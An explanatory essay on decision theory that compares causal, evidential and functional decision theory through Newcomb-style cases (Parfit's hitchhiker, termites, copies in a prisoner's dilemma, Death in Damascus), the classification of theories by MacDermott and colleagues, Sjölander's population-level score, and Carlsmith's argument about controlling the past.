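Derek Parfit's hitchhiker is a more uncomfortable case for two-boxers. A driver finds a woman dying in the desert and offers to take her to town if she will pay \$1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Suppose that being left to die is as bad as losing \$1,000,000. If the woman is someone who would pay, her expected loss is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = \$10,990. If she isn't, it is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = \$990,000. Yet once she is in town, she should keep her money according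 to causal decision theory. The same holds for evidential decision theory, because she already knows that she is safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares think she should pay. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one were bound. They also find it suspicious that causal decision theory implies its followers should stop using it before they face such problems. They report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept this consequence.

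It may not be a serious defect. A poker player could have good reason to take a drug that makes her reckless, if her opponents fold against reckless players, but this wouldn't make her reckless bets good. Many people feel that the hitchhiker should pay, but they may be thinking about gratitude and keeping promises, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares also have a theory of how to choose when it is too late to shape one's character. *Functional decision theory* (FDT) treats an agent as carrying out a mathematical function that takes her beliefs and aims as input and outputs an act. When she compares her options, she intervenes on the function's output.

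They explain this with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly, both will show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. If we suppose that the sum has a different answer, we should suppose that both displays are different too. In the same way, a predictor with an accurate model of the agent makes its forecast by working out what her decision function will produce.

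Write *F* for the function's output. The graph for Newcomb's problem is then

F → act → outcome

F → prediction → outcome

and the expected utility of an act is

$$EU_{\text{FDT}}(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid do(F = a))\, U(o).$$

Setting *F* changes both the act and the forecast. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing therefore has an expected value of \$990,000 and two-boxing \$11,000. The forecast changes because the agent assumes that if her function gave a different answer, a good model of it would too, not because a signal travels back in time.

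Unlike Jeffrey's formula, FDT doesn't preserve every correlation. A lesion involves no prediction of what anyone will decide, so there is no arrow from *F* to cancer, and a follower of FDT who enjoys smoking will smoke. An evidential decision theorist might also smoke if she could first notice her own craving, so Yudkowsky and Soares offer a case in which self-knowledge doesn't help her.

A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her \$1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter asking for \$1,000. The predictor writes that it sends this letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. An evidential decision theorist who receives the letter pays, since paying is conclusive evidence that her house has no termites, even though her payment has no effect on whether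 it does. If 2% of houses have termites, people who would pay lose 0.98 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 1,000,000 = \$20,980 on average, and people who would refuse lose \$20,000. Under causal decision theory and FDT, she should refuse.

### The prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent who plays against someone who reasons exactly as she does, in a separate room. Her pay-offs are as follows:

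| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | \$1,000,000 | \$0 |
| Defect | \$1,001,000 | \$1,000 |

These are the pay-offs of Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice in place of the forecast. Under causal decision theory, defecting is therefore worth \$1,000 more than cooperating, however likely the copy is to cooperate, so the agent defects. Her copy reasons the same way, so they get \$1,000 each.

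Under FDT, do(F = cooperate) makes both players cooperate and do(F = defect) makes both defect. Cooperating is worth \$1,000,000 and defecting is worth \$1,000, so both players cooperate. Evidential decision theory gives the same values, because the agent's choice is conclusive evidence of her copy's.

The copy need not be exact. Suppose there is a probability *s* that the other player computes the same function, and that otherwise he cooperates with probability *c* whatever she does. Then

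$$EU(\text{cooperate}) - EU(\text{defect}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,s - 1{,}000.$$

The *c* cancels out, and FDT recommends cooperating whenever *s* is above 0.1%.

This case also shows that FDT involves more than choosing a good disposition. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, imagine two programs with the same source code. The code produces a decision rule in each machine:

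source code → agent's rule → agent's act

source code → copy's rule → copy's act

Changing the rule in the agent's machine does not change the rule in the copy's machine, so an agent who intervenes on her own rule, understood as a physical thing, will still defect. A programmer who could edit the source code before anyone copied it would make both programs cooperate, and a causal decision theorist would approve. But neither program is in the programmer's position. To recommend cooperation, FDT has to treat the two rules as one logical object, so that intervening on it changes what both programs do.

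### When two systems compute the same function

It is often unclear whether two systems compute the same function. A program that doubles a number and one that adds the number to itself use different steps but always return the same result. A third program might double every number below a million and return zero for the rest. Anyone who tested it only on small numbers would think it computed the same function too.

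The question is harder for predictors. Suppose one predictor simulates the agent's reasoning, another analyses her handwriting, and both are right 99% of the time. FDT recommends taking one box with the first predictor and both boxes with the second, provided that her handwriting doesn't depend on what her decision function would produce. If a predictor instead asks her friends, who have some idea of how she thinks, the agent has to judge how far their answers would have differed if her function had given a different output. A gap of just over 0.1 percentage points in the probability of a full box is enough to favour one-boxing, so a small disagreement about what counts as modelling her can reverse the recommendation.

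Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the dependence can be partial. An error in the predictor's model weakens the connection without removing it, much as a faulty circuit makes one calculator a less reliable guide to another's output. They don't offer a general method for finding such connections. FDT takes a graph of these connections as an input, just as causal decision theory takes a causal graph. Yudkowsky and Soares describe learning FDT's graph from observation and experiment as perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

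MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's "epistemic problem". Causal decision theory doesn't share it, because an experimenter could in principle learn the effects of each act by assigning acts at random to people facing the decision problem, in a way the predictor could not foresee. Nobody has described an experiment that would reveal the effects of changing a logical fact.

### Supposing that a function gives a different output

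It isn't clear what it would mean to intervene on a mathematical fact, such as a function's output for a certain input. Someone can push a barometer's needle, but a function that gives "one box" for an input could not have given "both boxes" for it, any more than 6288 + 1048 could have been 7337. If that sum had been 7337, would 6288 + 1049 have been 7338, or would only the one sum have changed? Pearl's procedure answers such questions by keeping every other equation as it was, but in arithmetic the other equations contradict the new one.

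Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that supposition may turn out to be contradictory. An agent also needs to know only how a particular forecast would differ if her decision function had a different output, which doesn't require a complete theory of impossible suppositions. People often seem able to judge how their decisions bear on others' predictions of them.

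The comparison with mathematicians helps only while the agent doesn't know her function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a follower of FDT may be almost certain that she will take one box and must still consider what would happen if she took both. She is then closer to a mathematician who asks what would follow if a theorem she has already proved were false. An agent can still use FDT if somebody gives her the graph. The arrow from *F* to the prediction, and the absence of one from *F* to cancer, determine what the theory recommends.

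They also argue that causal decision theory relies on impossible suppositions of its own. If the predictor is perfect, a two-boxer who thinks "if I had taken one box, I would have got nothing" is imagining a mistake that the predictor can't make.

They illustrate the problem with a story in which Death has infallibly predicted whether a woman will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting for her there. She is in Damascus, surviving is worth \$1,000,000 to her, and travelling to Aleppo costs \$1,000. Suppose she is 70% confident that she will stay, and so 70% confident that Death will be in Damascus. Causal decision theory values going to Aleppo at 0.7 × 1,000,000 − 1,000 = \$699,000. Someone offers her, for \$1, a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. Letting the coin choose the city gives her a real 50% chance of survival and is worth about \$499,500. If she follows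 causal decision theory, she turns it down and sets off for Aleppo, although she knows that she will die in whichever city she chooses for herself.

If she reconsiders on the way, her confidence about where Death will be should change, and so will the advice. But whatever her probabilities are, at least one city looks about as good as the coin. Under FDT, she should buy the coin.

### Classifying theories by what they condition on and set

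MacDermott and colleagues give each variable in a causal graph a second variable, its *mechanism*, which determines how the first responds to its causes. The mechanism of an act is the agent's *decision rule*, which assigns an act to each thing she might observe. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast depends on the rule:

rule → act → outcome

rule → prediction → outcome

They then classify theories by two questions. The first is whether the theory conditions, intervenes on a physical variable, or intervenes on a logical one. The second is whether it is *updateful*, evaluating acts given what the agent has observed, or *updateless*, evaluating whole rules as if she had not yet observed anything.

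The second distinction matters when both boxes are transparent. The predictor now puts the million in the second box if and only if it expects the agent to leave the \$1,000 behind on seeing that box full. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent would take both boxes if the second were empty. If her rule is to leave the \$1,000 when she sees the million, her expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = \$990,010. If her rule is always to take both boxes, it is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = \$11,000. But once she can see the million, taking both boxes gets her \$1,001,000 and taking only the second gets her \$1,000,000.

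The two questions give six theories:

| Theory | How it evaluates options | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Sets the act | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Sets the act as a logical variable | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
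| Updateless CDT | Sets the rule | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Sets the rule as a logical variable | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The table separates FDT's updatelessness from its use of logical interventions, which are easy to confuse. FDT's advice about transparent boxes comes from its updatelessness and requires nothing unusual about causation, since updateless CDT gives the same advice. Only the case of the exact copy requires a logical intervention, and only for theories that use interventions.

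Updateless EDT agrees with FDT in all three problems, and it also refuses to pay in the termite case, because a rule of paying costs \$980 more on average. It needs only ordinary conditional probabilities. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. The two may disagree about the smoking lesion, but some philosophers consider that problem poorly defined.

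All three updateless theories can require an agent to leave behind \$1,000 that she can see, even when she would lose nothing else she can see by taking it. Someone who finds this absurd has a reason to reject these theories that doesn't depend on any view about causation or logic.

### Setting the theory for a whole population

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) imagines a policy-maker who can intervene on which decision theory people follow, through education or regulation. Sjölander scores a theory *d* by $E(U(d))$, the average utility in the population if the policy-maker set everyone's theory to *d*.

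In his model of Newcomb's problem, the theory affects both the act and the prediction:

theory → act → outcome

theory → prediction → outcome

Write *x* for the small sum, *z* for the large one, and $p_d$ for the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing when everyone follows *d*. If CDT makes everyone take both boxes and EDT makes everyone take one, then

$$E(U(\text{CDT})) = x + z(1 - p_{\text{CDT}}), \qquad E(U(\text{EDT})) = z(1 - p_{\text{EDT}}).$$

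CDT scores higher if and only if

$$p_{\text{CDT}} - p_{\text{EDT}} < \frac{x}{z}.$$

With payoffs of \$1,000 and \$1,000,000, the right-hand side is 0.001. CDT therefore does better only if switching 1,000 people from EDT to CDT would add, on average, less than one forecast of two-boxing.

The answer depends on what the predictor looks at. If it uses only age, sex and schooling, and teaching people a decision theory changes none of these, the two probabilities are equal and CDT wins by \$1,000. If it also reads faces, and CDT raises the chance of a two-boxing forecast by five percentage points, EDT wins by \$49,000. The predictor's past accuracy isn't enough to determine which theory wins. For example, if schooling influences which theory people follow, a predictor who relied on it might have been usually right until the policy-maker intervened.

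Sjölander makes several assumptions:

- Each agent has correct beliefs about the expectations that her own theory uses. For EDT, these are expectations in the actual population, before the policy-maker changes anything.
- In that population, two-boxers are more likely than one-boxers to face a two-boxing forecast, by a margin of more than *x*/*z*. Otherwise EDT would recommend two boxes as well.
- The act has no effect on the prediction, and the theory affects utility only through the act and the prediction.
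- Two theories that recommend the same act to everyone lead to the same chance of a two-boxing forecast.

The third assumption excludes other effects of a theory, such as making people anxious. Without the fourth, a theory could do better just by making its followers harder to predict. Sjölander also shows that a theory that requires people to randomise can sometimes beat both CDT and EDT, depending on how the forecasts respond.

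He presents the score as an objective way to compare theories, which he thinks the debate has lacked. But a two-boxer can accept every step and still take both boxes, because the score helps a policy-maker decide what to teach, and a person in front of the boxes isn't making that decision. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces the disagreement to the choice of independent variable, which is what an experimenter varies. Two-boxers do better if the experimenter assigns acts, and one-boxers do better if he assigns decision theories that the predictor can detect. Greene doesn't think the wealth of evidential decision theorists vindicates their theory, because their success in Newcomb's problem does not carry over to other problems.

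### Whether a chooser can control a past prediction

Some one-boxers say that the agent controls the forecast, even though it is in the past. Joe Carlsmith defends a claim of this kind in "Can you control the past?". His main example is an agent who has an exact copy in an identical room light years away. If she writes "hello" on her whiteboard, "hello" appears on the copy's whiteboard too, so she seems able to write on a board that no signal from her could reach in time.

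*Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a reply addressed to Carlsmith, attributes the apparent magic to a faulty framing. A plainer description is that a single computation runs in two places and moves two hands. The claim doesn't imply that anyone changes the past, since the forecast doesn't change from "both boxes" to "one box" when the agent makes up her mind.

Whether this is control depends on what one holds fixed. By the success-rate measure, the agent has perfect control over the distant board, because "hello" appears there whenever she tries to put it there and doesn't whenever she tries to put "goodbye" there. But this measure compares cases in which the copy does different things. If each column of her decision table specifies what the copy writes, then within a column the copy writes the same thing whichever act she chooses, so she has no influence over it. To give her control,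 one must replace these columns with something like "the two boards match", just as one can replace the possible forecasts in Newcomb's problem with "the prediction is correct". The new columns, however, depend causally on her act.

Under Carlsmith's claim, control also lacks some of its familiar features. Control is usually one-way, as when a driver controls her car, but the copy controls the agent's board exactly as much as she controls his. She can decide what is written on both boards, but she can't make them differ. Anyone who accepts the claim also has to abandon the ordinary view, described in *The Practical arrow*, that we control some of the future but not the past.

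Carlsmith's view allows control without causation, whereas on David Albert's view we can sometimes cause past events without controlling them. Stradis (2022), in *Backward Causation*, defends Albert's view against the objection that it would let us control the past.

A one-boxer also has to explain why a smoker doesn't control whether she has Fisher's gene, since her smoking is evidence about that too. One answer is that the copy's board matches the agent's whatever her reason for writing. Even if she writes on a whim, or lets the number of letters in a sentence decide, the copy will do the same. If people smoked or abstained for such arbitrary reasons, their smoking would not be evidence about their genes. This makes the word "control" more natural for an exact copy than for a predictor who is merely good at judging character, and who might fail if people began to choose on a whim.

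The agent loses this kind of control if something intervenes on her act in the strict sense. If a random twitch moved her hand and left a mark on her board, no mark would appear on the copy's board. Her writing matches the copy's only when it comes from the program they share, and an intervention on the act would cut the connection between that program and her writing.
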